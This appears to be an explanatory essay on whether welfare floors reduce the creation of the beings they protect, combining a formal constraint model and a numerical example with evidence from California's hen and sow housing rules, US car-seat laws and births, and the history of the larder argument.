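# Do Welfare Floors Discourage the Creation of the Beings They Protect?

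## How can a welfare floor lead to fewer beings being created?

A welfare floor is a rule that no covered being may have lifetime welfare below a stated level. Lifetime welfare is how well a being's whole life goes, on balance, for that being. Animal-protection laws and parents' duties to their children work roughly like floors, although they usually set conditions such as space, food and schooling because nobody can legislate welfare directly. Some philosophers want similar protection for computer minds, if any turn out to be conscious.

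Many protective rules cover beings that will exist whatever anyone decides, but people choose whether to create farm animals, children and computer minds. A welfare floor can make creating them more expensive, so a rule meant to improve their lives may result in fewer of them being created. Economists encounter this problem when they study livestock and fertility. Philosophers treat it as part of population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in how many beings exist, or in which ones do.

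A welfare floor can lead to fewer beings being created because it increases the resources each one requires. If a law sets a minimum space per hen, an egg company's owners may keep fewer hens because extra space costs money. The law also obliges parents to feed, house and school any child they have, and a couple using a fertility clinic may stop at one child if they cannot afford to do all that for two. Similarly, a software company may consider running ten thousand copies of a digital mind (a mind that runs on a computer) for its customers, but have to use extra computing time to meet a rule that every copy must have a decent existence. The owners, the couple and the customers are principals, meaning people whose wishes an AI or an institution serves and who can decide whether to create beings. The hens, the second child and the copies are possible beings, which will exist under some of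 the available choices but not others. Once such a being exists, the floor covers it and it becomes a protected being.

The digital case has a wider range of outcomes than the other two. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that biology limits how much joy a human can feel and how many children a human can have, and both limits may be looser for machine minds. If so, their number and welfare would depend much more on what people are willing to pay for.

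Setting a welfare floor requires a scale of lifetime welfare with a zero level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. A life above zero is worth living. The economists Espinosa and Treich (2024), in *The Animal-Welfare Levy*, follow their field's usual convention of treating a life at zero as equivalent to nonexistence, though they admit that this raises a difficult philosophical issue. The zero point can be defined in more than one way. Espinosa and Treich (2020), in *Animal welfare*, mention two definitions of a life worth living: a life with more pleasure than pain, and a life better than an empty one. The philosopher Johann Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, instead calls a life not worth living if it is worse than one spent in a permanent coma.

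People also disagree about where real lives fall on the scale. For their 2020 article, Espinosa and Treich described seven ways of rearing broilers (chickens kept for meat) to respondents in France, from the most intensive to one in which the chicken dies of natural causes at age six. Most of the farm-animal experts thought the life worth living from the fourth scenario on, and most students from the fifth. Half of the animal-ethics experts agreed at the sixth, and most animal activists only at the seventh. The groups were small and the farm experts often work with the industry, so the survey does not settle where zero is. But it does show that two people could both support a floor "at zero" and have very different rearing conditions in mind.

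### Why an empty population satisfies the floor

If several principals share one AI that makes plans on their behalf, they first have to agree on what it should maximise. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out the main candidates from bargaining theory. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't reach an agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. A third option is to maximise the sum of the parties' utilities, though this can leave one of them worse off than with no deal.

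Each of these objectives is built from the principals' utilities, so a hen's welfare counts only to the extent that some principal cares about hens. Even a party to the deal can lose out if the principals choose the objective badly. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) notes that maximising the first player's utility with no regard for the second is Pareto optimal, which means that no alternative would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Beings outside the deal have even less protection. One remedy is to keep the agreed objective and add the floor as a separate constraint.

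Write *p* for a plan, *W(p)* for its score on the agreed objective, *N(p)* for the set of covered beings that exist under the plan, and *wᵢ(p)* for the lifetime welfare of being *i*. The AI's task is then:

maximise *W(p)*, subject to *wᵢ(p)* ≥ *f* for every being *i* in *N(p)*.

The set *N(p)* depends on the plan. If the plan creates nobody and no covered being already exists, *N(p)* is empty, so there is no *i* whose welfare could fall below *f*, and the constraint holds. It is vacuously true, just as "every hen on this farm has a square metre to herself" is true of a farm without hens. A floor that applies only if the being exists is a conditional floor, and creating nobody satisfies it.

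The same logic applies to one being at a time. If a plan satisfies the constraint, the same plan without one of its possible beings also satisfies it, as long as the others fare no worse. Adding a being, however, can break the constraint. The constraint gives the principals no reason to create beings, though they may want a great many. The AI will not necessarily choose the empty plan, because the objective *W* still decides among all the plans that satisfy the constraint.

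A company could not satisfy the rule "Run at least a hundred copies, each with welfare of at least *f*" by running no copies. But that rule combines a floor with a quota, and hardly anyone would accept an equivalent rule about having children.

Conditional floors closely resemble a principle in moral philosophy that Frick defends and calls the Threshold Requirement. He argues that a person has a moral reason to ensure that, if they create someone, that someone's life is at least worth living. Because the requirement is conditional, a person can comply either by creating someone and giving them a life worth living or by creating nobody. Frick compares this to promising. Someone who stays at home instead of walking a neighbour's dog violates the standard that promises must be kept only if they promised to walk it. Being able to keep a promise also doesn't give someone a reason to make it.

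Frick's structure also covers the case in which no effort would be enough. If a child would have a disease so severe that nothing could make its life worth living, the only way to comply is not to have the child, so the conditional reason becomes an unconditional reason against creating it. The formal constraint has the same effect, since no permitted plan includes a being that cannot reach *f* under any plan. But Frick's threshold is at the zero level, whereas a welfare floor may be well above it. He is also describing a moral reason, which other reasons might outweigh, while the AI's constraint is absolute.

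### What a creator can do about it

From here on, "a creator" means one principal, or several who already agree, deciding how many beings to make. A creator facing a welfare floor can raise the welfare of the beings it makes, make fewer of them, or make beings the rule does not cover, such as by moving to another country or switching to another species. As an example of the last response, *Five insights from farm animal economics* notes that blocking factory farms locally can mean that animals live in worse conditions elsewhere.

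These responses can occur together. A farmer who gives every hen more space and keeps fewer hens has combined the first two. The main question is how much of each response a given floor produces.

In an example with made-up numbers, a creator wants beings for what they produce and does not care about their welfare at all. The first being is worth 99 to the creator, the second 98, and the *n*th 100 − *n*. Creating a being and keeping it at lifetime welfare *w* costs 40 + 4*w*, so each extra unit of welfare costs 4. Welfare cannot fall below −5, because a being treated any worse would be of no use.

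With no floor, the creator has no reason to pay for welfare and keeps every being at −5, so each costs 40 − 20 = 20. The creator makes beings until the value of the next one falls to its cost, which happens when 100 − *n* = 20. It makes 80 beings, all with lives below the zero level.

With a floor *f* of 0 or more, the creator still pays for no more welfare than it must, so every being gets exactly *f* and costs 40 + 4*f*. The creator stops adding beings where 100 − *n* = 40 + 4*f*, which gives *n* = 60 − 4*f*. In the table, the creator's net gain is the beings' total worth to the creator minus their total cost.

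| Floor | Welfare of each being | Cost of each being | Number created | Creator's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −5 | 20 | 80 | 3,160 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 1,770 |
| 5 | 5 | 60 | 40 | 780 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 70 | 30 | 435 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 190 |
| 15 | 15 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At a floor of 15, the highest in the table, each being would cost 100, more than even the first one is worth, so the creator makes none. This complies with the rule, but no being benefits from the floor.

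The stopping rule is standard economics. Espinosa and Treich's levy paper applies it to meat-eating, with people consuming animals up to the number at which the benefit of one more equals the cost of producing it. A regulator then imposes a welfare standard, which improves each animal's life and adds to its cost. They find that the regulator may need two instruments to reach the best outcome, a standard for the quality of the animals' lives and a levy or subsidy for their number. Eichner and Runkel, in *Animal Welfare, Moral Consumers and the Optimal Regulation of Animal Food Production*, also separate the two, and recommend taxing the output of animal food and subsidizing its quality. A floor on its own sets quality directly and changes the number as a side effect. In Eichner and Runkel's model, the market produces too much animal food of too low a quality, so some fall in output is desirable.

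Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Animal Welfare Economics*, use a hypothetical barn of fixed size to show that profit can favor crowding that lowers hens' welfare, even if welfare and egg-laying go closely together. Their example answers the objection that it is too cynical to assume an indifferent creator goes all the way down to the minimum, since farmers often say that only happy animals are profitable. Each hen is happiest when about 298,000 share the barn, and lays the most eggs when there are 333,000. But the owner earns money on the eggs from the whole barn, so once space is scarce, the most profitable number of hens is not the best one for their welfare. Profit peaks at 1.97 million hens, each laying less than a third of what it could. Lusk and Norwood say the figures are illustrative, and the gap in a real barn may well be smaller.

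The table leaves out the third response, in which the creator makes beings of a kind that the rule does not cover. Suppose these serve it less well, so each is worth 30 less, but it can still keep them at −5 for a cost of 20. It would then make up to 50 of them. With a floor of 2, the creator still does better with the covered kind and makes 52 of those. With a floor of 3, it would make only 48 covered beings, so it does better to switch entirely, making 50 beings at −5 and no protected beings. Someone who only counted the beings would see a fall from 80 to 50 and might conclude that the floor had prevented some lives and presumably improved the rest, but it improved none.

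### How large the fall is

Two things govern the size of the fall in the example: what compliance costs, and how much the creator wants more beings.

A welfare floor reduces the number of beings created by less when welfare is cheaper to provide. If a unit of welfare cost 1 instead of 4, the creator would make 65 beings with no floor and 50 with a floor of 10. That is a fall of 15, compared with 60 at the original cost.

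The effect of the creator's demand is less simple, because both its height and its shape matter. If the *n*th being is worth 200 − *n* and costs are as in the table, the creator makes 180 beings with no floor and 120 with a floor of 10. The floor still reduces the number by 60, but that is a third of the population rather than three quarters. If the creator instead wants exactly ten beings, each worth 100 to it, and has no use for an eleventh, it makes ten under any floor up to 15 and none under a higher floor. A regulator who raised the floor in small steps would then see no effect on numbers until the step that reduced them to zero.

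Farms raise animals to meet customer demand, and customers pay for a welfare floor through higher prices. Tilburg University's *More animal welfare eggs lead to disparity in consumer welfare* reports that after a ban removed battery eggs, the cheapest kind, from shops, barn eggs became the new minimum, but their price did not fall to the old price of battery eggs. Low-income households bore the loss. How far the number of hens falls depends on how many fewer eggs these households buy when the price rises.

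A welfare floor can also have the opposite effect, because customers want eggs rather than hens. According to Lusk and Norwood, a cage-free barn needs more hens than battery cages do to produce the same number of eggs. If people keep buying almost as many eggs, a ban on cages will therefore increase the number of hens. In their hypothetical barn, by contrast, a hen with more space lays far more eggs. The profit-maximising barn produces 212.8 million eggs a year from 1.97 million hens, but about 608,000 hens laying at their best rate of 350 a year could match that in a little under two barns. So a floor can raise or lower the number of animals needed for a given output, depending on how better conditions affect each animal's output. In the table, a being produces the same amount whatever its welfare, a simplification that matters when applying the table to livestock.

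Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2013), in *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility*, study a version of this mechanism in fertility economics, where the floor is on what parents must transfer to each child. A negative floor lets parents take some of the child's later earnings, a floor of zero lets children keep all they earn, and a positive floor gives them a claim on their parents' income. Parents in the model keep having children until the benefit of one more equals the cost of rearing it plus the cost of the transfer it will receive. A higher floor raises the cost of the transfer, just as *f* raises the cost of a being in the table.

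They begin with an extreme case in which adults get no pleasure from having children, raising a child is costly, and children keep all their wages, so no one has children. But production needs workers, so when the adults are old there is nothing to consume and their savings are worthless. The adults would all have been better off having children who gave them part of their wages. No adult can fix this alone, because one family's children make no difference to the total supply of labour, and an unborn child cannot sign a contract to repay its parents.

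This floor applies to transfers, not welfare, and the stark case is extreme by design. The more useful general result is that fertility is inefficiently low where the floor binds. Some other feasible arrangement, with more people, would make at least one person who exists in both arrangements better off and none of them worse off. The loss falls on people who exist either way, so the result does not assume that children who are never born have lost anything.

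A welfare floor does not lead parents to have fewer children if they care enough about their children to give more than the minimum anyway. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt find that the outcome in this case is efficient and the same as it would be with no minimum.

A floor reduces creation most when the creator cares least about the beings' welfare, as the example also shows. If each unit of a being's welfare, up to 12, is worth 5 to the creator and still costs 4, the creator will raise every being to 12 without any rule and make 72 of them. A floor of 5 or 10 therefore has no effect. A floor of 15 reduces the number to 60, whereas the indifferent creator would make none at that floor.

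Real parents can only influence a child's lifetime welfare, not choose it. Even those who expect their child to fare far better than the floor may be unable to guarantee that the child will reach it, because of illness or bad luck. If the rule punishes the outcome rather than a lack of effort, even devoted parents would have to weigh the risk of punishment when deciding whether to have a child.

### Which lives go missing

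A welfare floor may reduce the number of beings by preventing bad lives, by preventing good ones, or by leading somebody to get rid of beings that are already alive. People arguing about floors often conflate these quite different outcomes.

When a floor of 0 replaces no floor, the population in the example goes from 80 beings at −5 to 60 beings at 0, so 20 beings that would have had lives not worth living never exist. Espinosa and Treich model a levy that discourages the creation of such animals, and they count each avoided life as a gain in animal welfare. In this example, the gain would be 20 × 5 = 100 units. They remark that these beneficiaries are unusual because none of them exist.

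It is easy to assume that higher floors must then be preventing good lives, but the comparison needs care. With a floor of 10 the creator makes 20 beings, 60 fewer than with no floor. All 60 would have lived at −5. As long as the alternative is no rule at all, a floor imposed on this creator never prevents a single good life, however high it is. Good lives go missing when the alternative is a lower floor. If a legislature raises the floor from 5 to 10, the number falls from 40 to 20, and the 20 missing beings would have had lives worth living. (Whether the smaller and better-off population is worse overall is a further question.)

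A welfare floor can also prevent good lives where creators were already treating beings well without any law. Lusk and Norwood think that beef cattle on pasture live fairly good lives, with food, medicine and protection from predators. A floor so demanding that it drove pasture farmers out of business would prevent such lives. The larder argument, the claim that eating meat benefits farm animals because they would not exist without the demand for it, depends on lives like these, and the 80 beings at −5 do not support it.

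The conditional floor treats removing beings that already exist differently from not creating them. A hen that is alive today will have existed under every plan still open to the farmer, so she is in *N(p)* whatever he does, and he can no longer satisfy the floor by not creating her. Killing her does not take her out of the set either, because the floor concerns her lifetime welfare. If her life so far adds up to 3, the floor is 5, and she could have reached 8, then killing her now leaves her at 3 and breaks the rule. Killing her could help the farmer comply only if the rest of her life would lower her total.

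Real rules seldom have this form. A law requiring a certain amount of space for every hen on the premises applies to the hens present at inspection, so a farmer with too many hens can comply by slaughtering half of them. Legislators may never have intended this killing, and preventing it takes a different kind of safeguard, for beings that already exist.

Few people would kill every animal on a factory farm rather than let it go on living there. Lusk and Norwood ask why someone who is unwilling to kill an animal in those conditions should, reasoning as a strict utilitarian, prevent an identical animal from being born into them. Whether to kill an animal and whether to prevent its birth are nearly the same question for a newly hatched chick, since almost its whole life lies ahead, but not for an older animal. A hen near the end of a wretched life might have a tolerable month left, and living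 through it would be better for her even though her life as a whole was not worth living. Someone could decline to kill her and still think that nobody should have created her. Many people who are not strict utilitarians also object to killing in a way that they do not object to leaving a barn empty, so their reluctance to kill is weak evidence that they think the lives in that barn are worth starting.

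## Have real protections reduced the number of animals and children?

California voters approved minimum living space for farm animals in 2008 and again in 2018. Economists have compared the state's egg and pork markets with what they would expect without the rules. American laws on car safety seats provide evidence about children. Each of these rules makes an animal or a child more expensive to raise, though none guarantees a level of lifetime welfare.

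After a rule takes effect, the number of animals or children can fall for other reasons, such as disease on farms or a change in how many children people want. So each study has to estimate what would have happened without the rule, and most objections are about how good that estimate is.

### Hens in California

Proposition 2, which voters passed in 2008, required farmers from January 2015 to give each laying hen enough room to lie down, turn around and spread both wings without touching another hen or the side of the enclosure. A separate law applied the same standard to eggs from other states.

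In *The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices, Consumer Welfare*, Mullally and Lusk (2018) estimate that by July 2016 California had about 35% fewer laying hens and produced about 35% fewer eggs than it would have without the housing restrictions. They used sixteen years of monthly data on egg production and farmers' input prices to forecast production without the restrictions, and tested for when the actual figures departed from their earlier pattern.

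California's raw egg production totals fit this estimate. Purdue University's *California animal welfare laws led to higher egg prices, lower production* reports that the state produced more than 5 billion eggs a year from 2008 to 2013, about 4.6 billion in 2014, and fewer than 3.5 billion in both 2015 and 2016. Farmers had started to comply early by removing one or more hens from each cage.

The forecast is the weak point, because nobody can observe what would have happened in California without the rules. The 35% would therefore include the effect of anything else that reduced egg farming there around 2015. A bird flu outbreak hit the American egg industry that year, and the recovery led to a glut and record-low prices, which could have discouraged Californian farmers even without the rules. But production was already falling in 2014, before the outbreak, so the rules are the better explanation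 for at least the start of the decline.

Mullally and Lusk could compare prices more directly, using five years of shop scanner data from three markets in California and three elsewhere. From December 2014 to September 2016, Californians paid about 22% more for a dozen eggs than they would have without the rules. The gap was about 33% at first and about 9% in the last six months, though the glut may explain some of the narrowing.

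California had 35% fewer hens, but in 2008 the state produced only 6.7% of the table eggs laid in the United States (5.2 billion of 77 billion). If it produced 35% less and farmers elsewhere changed nothing, the American total would fall by about 2.3%. But Mullally and Lusk found that out-of-state eggs made up for the lost Californian production until around the time the rules took effect, when imports into California fell too.

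*The Economics of Regulations on Hen Housing in California* (2010) predicted that eggs from other states would almost completely replace California's. Sumner, Matthews and colleagues collected costs from Californian farms for 2005 to 2007 and found that a dozen eggs cost about $1.05 to produce without cages, 41% more than the cost of about $0.75 with cages. They expected ordinary egg farming in California to disappear because most shoppers don't know or care which state an egg comes from.

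In their calculation for the whole country, if California's 6.7% of egg production is lost, the price has to rise until extra production elsewhere and lower purchases make up for the loss. If each 1% rise in price leads farmers to produce 5% more and shoppers to buy 0.2% less, the price has to rise by 6.7 ÷ (5 + 0.2), or about 1.3%. Shoppers would then buy 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26% fewer eggs, while farmers outside California would produce about 6% more. If farmers responded twice as strongly, purchases nationally would fall by 0.13%.

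On this forecast, nearly all the hens California lost would be replaced by hens elsewhere, in the same kind of cages as before, so the rule would have improved hardly any hens' lives.

In fact California's egg industry survived, and prices rose by much more than 1.3%. The rule on imports probably explains both. Sumner and colleagues had assumed that out-of-state eggs would be exempt. Because the state applied its standard to those eggs too, farmers elsewhere could no longer undercut Californian farms with eggs from ordinary cages, and Californian shoppers had to pay for the extra space wherever the hen lived. The outcome is therefore a poor test of the forecast, which was about a rule that covered only farms in the state.

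Even with the import rule, the effect on the American total was probably small. Sumner and colleagues report that, by most estimates, egg purchases fall by between 0.15% and 0.3% for each 1% rise in price. At 0.2%, a price rise of 22% would lead Californians to buy about 4% fewer eggs. They ate roughly 7.4 billion fresh eggs in 2008, so they would buy around 330 million fewer a year, which is 0.4% of American production. At the later price gap of 9%, the fall would be less than 0.2% of production. These figures are calculated from typical shopping habits, not from a count of eggs, and the drop in imports in 2015 may mean that the fall was larger for a while.

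### Pigs and Proposition 12

Proposition 12, which Californians passed in 2018, included a restriction on sales from the start. Its pork rules set a minimum space for breeding sows and ban the sale in California of pork that does not comply, whichever state it comes from. Enforcement of these rules began in July 2023, and they have been fully enforced since January 2024.

*California Retail Pork Prices and Consumption Two Years into the Proposition 12* (Lwin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses shop scanner data from July 2022 to June 2025 to compare changes in California with changes in the rest of the country. Its headline result is that the rule raised prices by 20% and reduced consumption by 15%, but the price figure is for regulated pork while the consumption figure is for all pork. The paper's detailed estimates allow a like-for-like comparison.

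| Product | Change in price | Change in amount bought |
|---|---|---|
| All pork | +16.5% | −15.4% |
| Four main regulated cuts | +23.7% | −20.9% |
| Loins | +32.4% | −31.1% |
| Ribs | +22.0% | −20.9% |
| Shoulders | +18.5% | −12.4% |
| Bacon | +12.9% | −12.4% |
| Sausages (exempt) | 0.0% | −0.3% |

The sausage results are the best reason to believe the rest of the table. Sausages come from the same animals as the regulated cuts and sell in the same shops, but Proposition 12 does not apply to them, and neither their price nor their sales changed much. The fall in purchases of the regulated cuts also showed no sign of fading after two years. However, the scanner data belong to a private company, so outsiders cannot easily check the results.

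*Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) extends the data to January 2026. California's share of US retail pork sales fell from 8.5% to 7.1%. If sales in the rest of the country had stayed constant, California's sales would have fallen by about 18%. But its share of exempt sausage sales also fell, from 7.4% to 7.0%, so the rule may not explain the whole decline.

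The 2026 paper also compares wholesale and retail prices. Complying added about 24 cents a pound to the wholesale price of pork, but the gap between shop prices in California and those elsewhere grew by about 73 cents, roughly three times as much. Some of the fall in purchases therefore reflects price increases added after the meat left the packing plant.

Neither paper counts pigs, and pork sales in one state are a poor substitute for a count. Sales fell 15.4% in California, which bought 8.8% of the country's retail pork, so the drop in the state's shops could have reduced national retail sales by at most about 1.4%. The number of pigs could have fallen by much less, because producers can sell the unwanted pork in other states or abroad. The scanner data also exclude restaurants, canteens and food processors, which take about a quarter of the compliant pork.

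The effect on animals overall is even harder to determine. If Californians replaced some of their pork with chicken, more animals may have died to feed them, because a chicken provides so much less meat than a pig. The space requirement is also for breeding sows, while most pork comes from their offspring. So if there are fewer pigs, the rule would not have given most of the missing ones more space.

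Official figures show no substantial drop in national pork production, which is now rising, according to *Are Welfare Laws Reshaping U.S. Animal Product Production And Trade?*, a 2026 analysis by the animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics. Pork exports to Mexico grew by about half between 2018 and 2024, and Faunalytics suggests that some of the non-compliant pork may be going there. The export growth is weak evidence of this because most of that period came before enforcement began. In Michigan, pig slaughter kept rising after a ban on gestation crates (narrow stalls for pregnant sows) took effect in 2020. But slaughterhouses can take pigs from other states, so the slaughter figures don't show how many sows Michigan's farmers kept. Faunalytics warns that its findings are correlations and don't establish causes.

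Congress may yet limit California's housing rules to farms within the state, like the rules that Sumner and colleagues modelled. Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* reports that in April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill, by 224 votes to 200, that would stop states from imposing housing standards on animals raised elsewhere. In September the Senate's agriculture committee advanced its own version without that provision, according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026), though senators could still add it. If the provision became law, farmers elsewhere could again sell cheaper, non-compliant eggs and pork in California, and the state's farms would be more likely to shrink than the national number of animals.

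### When better conditions take more animals

Sumner and colleagues collected figures that give some support to Lusk and Norwood's claim that cage-free barns need more hens than battery cages to produce the same number of eggs. Caged hens laid for about 80 weeks on average, compared with about 60 for hens in barns. More of the barn hens died, from disease and attacks by other hens. Barn hens also laid 2% to 10% of their eggs on the floor, where eggs are more likely to be unsaleable.

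The shorter laying period considerably increases the number of hens farmers bring into existence. If a hen lays the same number of eggs a week in either system, a farmer who switches to barns needs the same number of laying hens at any one time, but has to replace them every 60 weeks instead of every 80. Over the years that takes a third more hens, though an annual count of the laying hens on the farm would show no change.

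This could easily outweigh the effect of higher prices. If shop prices rose by the full 41% difference in production costs, and people bought 0.2% fewer eggs for each 1% increase in price, they would buy about 8% fewer. Because a given number of eggs would take a third more hens, farmers would still hatch about 22% more hens than before. Each hen would have a shorter life. Whether that life would be better depends on how much a hen benefits from the extra freedom and how bad the disease and pecking are. The 60-week figure dates from the 2000s, so the difference may be smaller in modern barns.

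The 35% fall in California's hens does not contradict this. Many farmers there complied at first by keeping fewer hens in each cage, and Mullally and Lusk's figure is for hens in the flock, not hens hatched. They estimate that the numbers of hens and eggs fell by about the same percentage, which suggests that the remaining hens each laid about as many eggs as before. That is some evidence against expecting gains per hen as large as those in Lusk and Norwood's hypothetical barn, although their barn is far more crowded than a real one is likely to be.

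A rule requiring meat chickens to be from breeds that take longer to reach the same weight could increase the number alive at any one time. Farmers would need no more chickens to produce a given amount of meat, but each would live longer before slaughter.

### Car seats and third children

American states began to require safety seats for young children in the late 1970s and have since raised the age limit repeatedly, to about eight in most of the country. Many cars cannot fit three child seats across the back, so the cost of complying jumps when parents of two young children have a third and may need a larger car.

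*Car Seats as Contraception* (Nickerson and Solomon, 2024) estimates that a woman with two children under her state's car seat age limit is 0.73 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year. About 9.4% of women aged 18 to 35 with two children give birth each year, so this is a reduction of about one-thirteenth. The paper estimates that car seat laws prevented 57 children from dying in car crashes nationwide in 2017 and led to 8,000 fewer births that year and 145,000 fewer since 1980.

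In an earlier draft, Nickerson and Solomon (2020) describe using census surveys to reconstruct the families of millions of women, then comparing families whose children were the same ages but who lived under different laws. A mother of a six-year-old and a four-year-old needs two car seats if her state's age limit is eight, but only one if it is five. They also allowed for differences in birth rates between counties and years, separately for women with no children, one child, two children and so on.

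Nickerson and Solomon found no significant effect on births among women with only one child, or among women with two children of whom only one needed a car seat. This largely answers the objection that an increasingly protective culture might lead to both stricter laws and smaller families. Such a culture would have to discourage births specifically when both existing children are young enough to need car seats.

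Some of these parents may only have been postponing a third child until the eldest no longer needed a seat. The 2020 draft uses simulations to estimate that about 71% of the reduction is permanent. Using only data from 2000 onwards, which cover women of every age from 18 to 35, it estimates that the annual chance of a birth fell by 0.48 percentage points instead of 0.73. Most of the missing births date from those years, so the smaller estimate deserves at least as much attention as the larger one.

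In the 2020 draft, having two children under the limit appears to *raise* the annual chance of a birth by about 1.1 percentage points in households with no man present, and by about 0.8 points in households with no car. This is strange because the laws should barely affect either group. A mother with no other adult in the household can put an older child in the front seat, and a family without a car has no car seats to fit.

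Nickerson and Solomon treat both results as support for their explanation, because births do not fall where it predicts no effect. Robert VerBruggen, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, finds the result for single mothers so bizarre that he wonders whether there is a mistake somewhere. His worry is reasonable, because a method that finds an effect of about one percentage point where there should be none could be wrong by a similar amount elsewhere, and the main effect is smaller than that. A less damaging explanation is that the surveys recorded car ownership and partners on the day of the interview, which could be years after the couple decided whether to have another child.

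Another weakness is that the surveys list only who lives in a household now, so the researchers had to infer a woman's past births from the ages of the children living with her. This method misses children who had died or who lived with their father. VerBruggen points out that this could bias the result if the laws sometimes lead a divorced mother to let the father take custody, because a child who had moved out would look like one who was never born.

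Parents can also comply without buying a bigger car. With narrow car seats, or narrow boosters for older children, which are cheap, three children can fit across the back of some quite small cars. This makes a large effect on births less plausible but still possible, because many parents may not know about narrow seats or may not want the daily trouble of buckling in three children side by side.

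Other families buy a larger car. Fillmore, Hall and Ho (2021), in *Do Car Seat Laws Cause People to Buy Larger Cars?*, compared households that had two or three children with households that had none, in states with different age limits. The families with children were more likely to own a larger vehicle, such as a minivan, and the gap was 7 or 8 percentage points wider where the limit was four or higher. The paper is an unfinished draft with some figures missing, so the exact size of the effect is unreliable. But it suggests that more families respond to the laws by buying a larger car than by forgoing a child.

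Not all parents obey car-seat laws, either. A study from Ohio State University found that the laws influence safety-conscious parents but have little effect on others, even where fines are higher. If richer parents are also more careful to comply, this may help explain why Nickerson and Solomon found a larger effect on births in richer households, even though those households can most easily afford a minivan.

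The number of deaths prevented is even less certain than the number of births. The most favourable estimate in the 2020 draft is 140 a year, and most versions of the analysis cannot rule out zero. The comparison comes to about 140 fewer births for each death prevented, and it leaves out any injuries that the seats prevent. Whether a birth that never happens belongs on the same scale as a child's death is a moral question.

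Compulsory schooling and bans on child labour would raise the cost of a child by removing what the child could have earned for the family, as Schoonbroodt and Tertilt model. Testing this on real laws is difficult because schooling also affects how many children the pupils themselves later have. If births fell twenty years after a country made school compulsory, the cause could be that children had become more expensive or that parents were better educated, and only the first would be the effect of a floor.

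### How large the effects are

In all three cases people created or bought less where the rule applied, but the effect looks very different next to the national total. (About 3.9 million babies were born in the United States in 2017.)

| Protection | Estimated fall where the rule applies | Size relative to the US total |
|---|---|---|
| Space for hens | 35% fewer hens in California | at most about 2.3% of eggs |
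| Space for sows | 15% less pork bought in California | at most about 1.4% of retail pork |
| Car seats | 8% lower annual chance of a birth, for women with two children under the limit | about 0.2% of births |

California's egg production fell by 35% partly because farmers in other states could take over some of it, so this figure, the largest of the percentages, is the least informative about how many animals exist. When a family decides against a third child, that child isn't born in another state instead, so the car-seat estimate, if it is right, is much closer to a true fall in numbers.

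These national figures are small mainly because each rule reached a small part of the country's farms, shoppers or parents. They would be a poor guide to the effect of a floor that applied everywhere, because production could not relocate and the fall would depend on how buyers reacted to higher prices. Sumner and colleagues assume that egg purchases fall by 0.2% for each 1% rise in price. The pork figures imply a fall of about 0.9%, though shortages of compliant pork may have contributed. If these rates held, a national rule that raised both prices by 20% would reduce egg purchases by about 4% and pork purchases by about 18%.

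A fall of that size would probably mean fewer pigs, unless the rule also reduced the amount of pork that each sow's offspring provided. The number of hens might not fall, because shortening the laying period from 80 weeks to 60 would more than offset a 4% drop in egg purchases.

The evidence that protection reduces numbers is therefore good for local egg production and pork sales, reasonable but disputed for births, and weak for the total number of animals. None of these rules came close to stopping creation altogether, whereas the highest floor in the numerical example does stop it. Americans kept buying eggs and pork at the higher prices, and most parents who wanted a third child seem to have had one despite the car-seat laws.

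## Do animals benefit from being bred for human use?

If welfare rules lead farmers to breed fewer hens and pigs, someone could object on behalf of the animals that never existed, some of which might have had decent lives. This objection applies the larder argument, which people have mostly used against vegetarians, to welfare rules. Delon's *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism* traces an early version of the argument to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

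Two British writers gave the argument its familiar form in the 1890s. The philosopher D. G. Ritchie repeated a saying that there would be no pigs if all the world were Jewish, and asked whether there would be any sheep or cattle, "well cared for, and guarded against starvation", if all the world were vegetarian. The essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Neither of them set out the steps, but the argument seems to need five:

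1. Farmers breed pigs because people want to eat them, so without that demand there would be hardly any pigs.
2. A farmed pig's life is worth living, even counting the slaughter.
3. It is better for a pig to have a life worth living than never to exist.
4. Therefore the demand for bacon benefits pigs.
5. Therefore concern for pigs gives nobody a reason to stop eating them.

Ritchie's remark about care and starvation supplies step 2, which Stephen's joke leaves out. Stephen also fails to distinguish pigs that are already alive from pigs that have yet to be bred. A pig on its way to the slaughterhouse would benefit if the demand for bacon collapsed that morning. The supposed interest in that demand belongs to the pigs that farmers will breed next.

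Step 4 follows from the first three. Step 5 also requires the assumption that someone who benefits an animal by creating it may then kill it.

### Salt's two replies

Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animal rights, quoted both passages and challenged the two men to defend or withdraw them. In *The Philosopher and the Pig*, Salt (1896) gives two replies, each against a different step of the argument.

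Salt's first reply, in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), is that nobody can show that being born is an advantage to the pig. We can call an existing animal happy or unhappy, but neither word applies to non-existence, so there is nothing to compare the animal's life with. He quotes the Roman poet Lucretius, who asked what harm it would have done us never to have been born.

Salt's reply attacks step 3, and he is right that a pig that is never bred isn't deprived of anything. But if nobody can compare a life with non-existence, his own side can't say that a pig in a filthy sty would have been better off never existing, which is what many people want to say about factory farms. Salt could answer that a wretched life is bad for the pig without any comparison, and that this is reason enough not to create it. But then a happy life is presumably good for the pig in the same way, and Stephen could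 drop the words "better for" from step 3 and say that breeding a pig gives it a life that is good for it. Salt would need some reason why bad lives count against breeding but good lives don't count in its favor.

R. M. Hare, a utilitarian philosopher (one who judges actions by how much welfare they produce), thought it made perfect sense to compare existence with non-existence. Delon quotes him as arguing that happy people are glad they exist, and so are presumably comparing the two. That inference seems hasty, because someone who is glad to be alive may only be thinking that life is good, and the people Hare consulted all exist.

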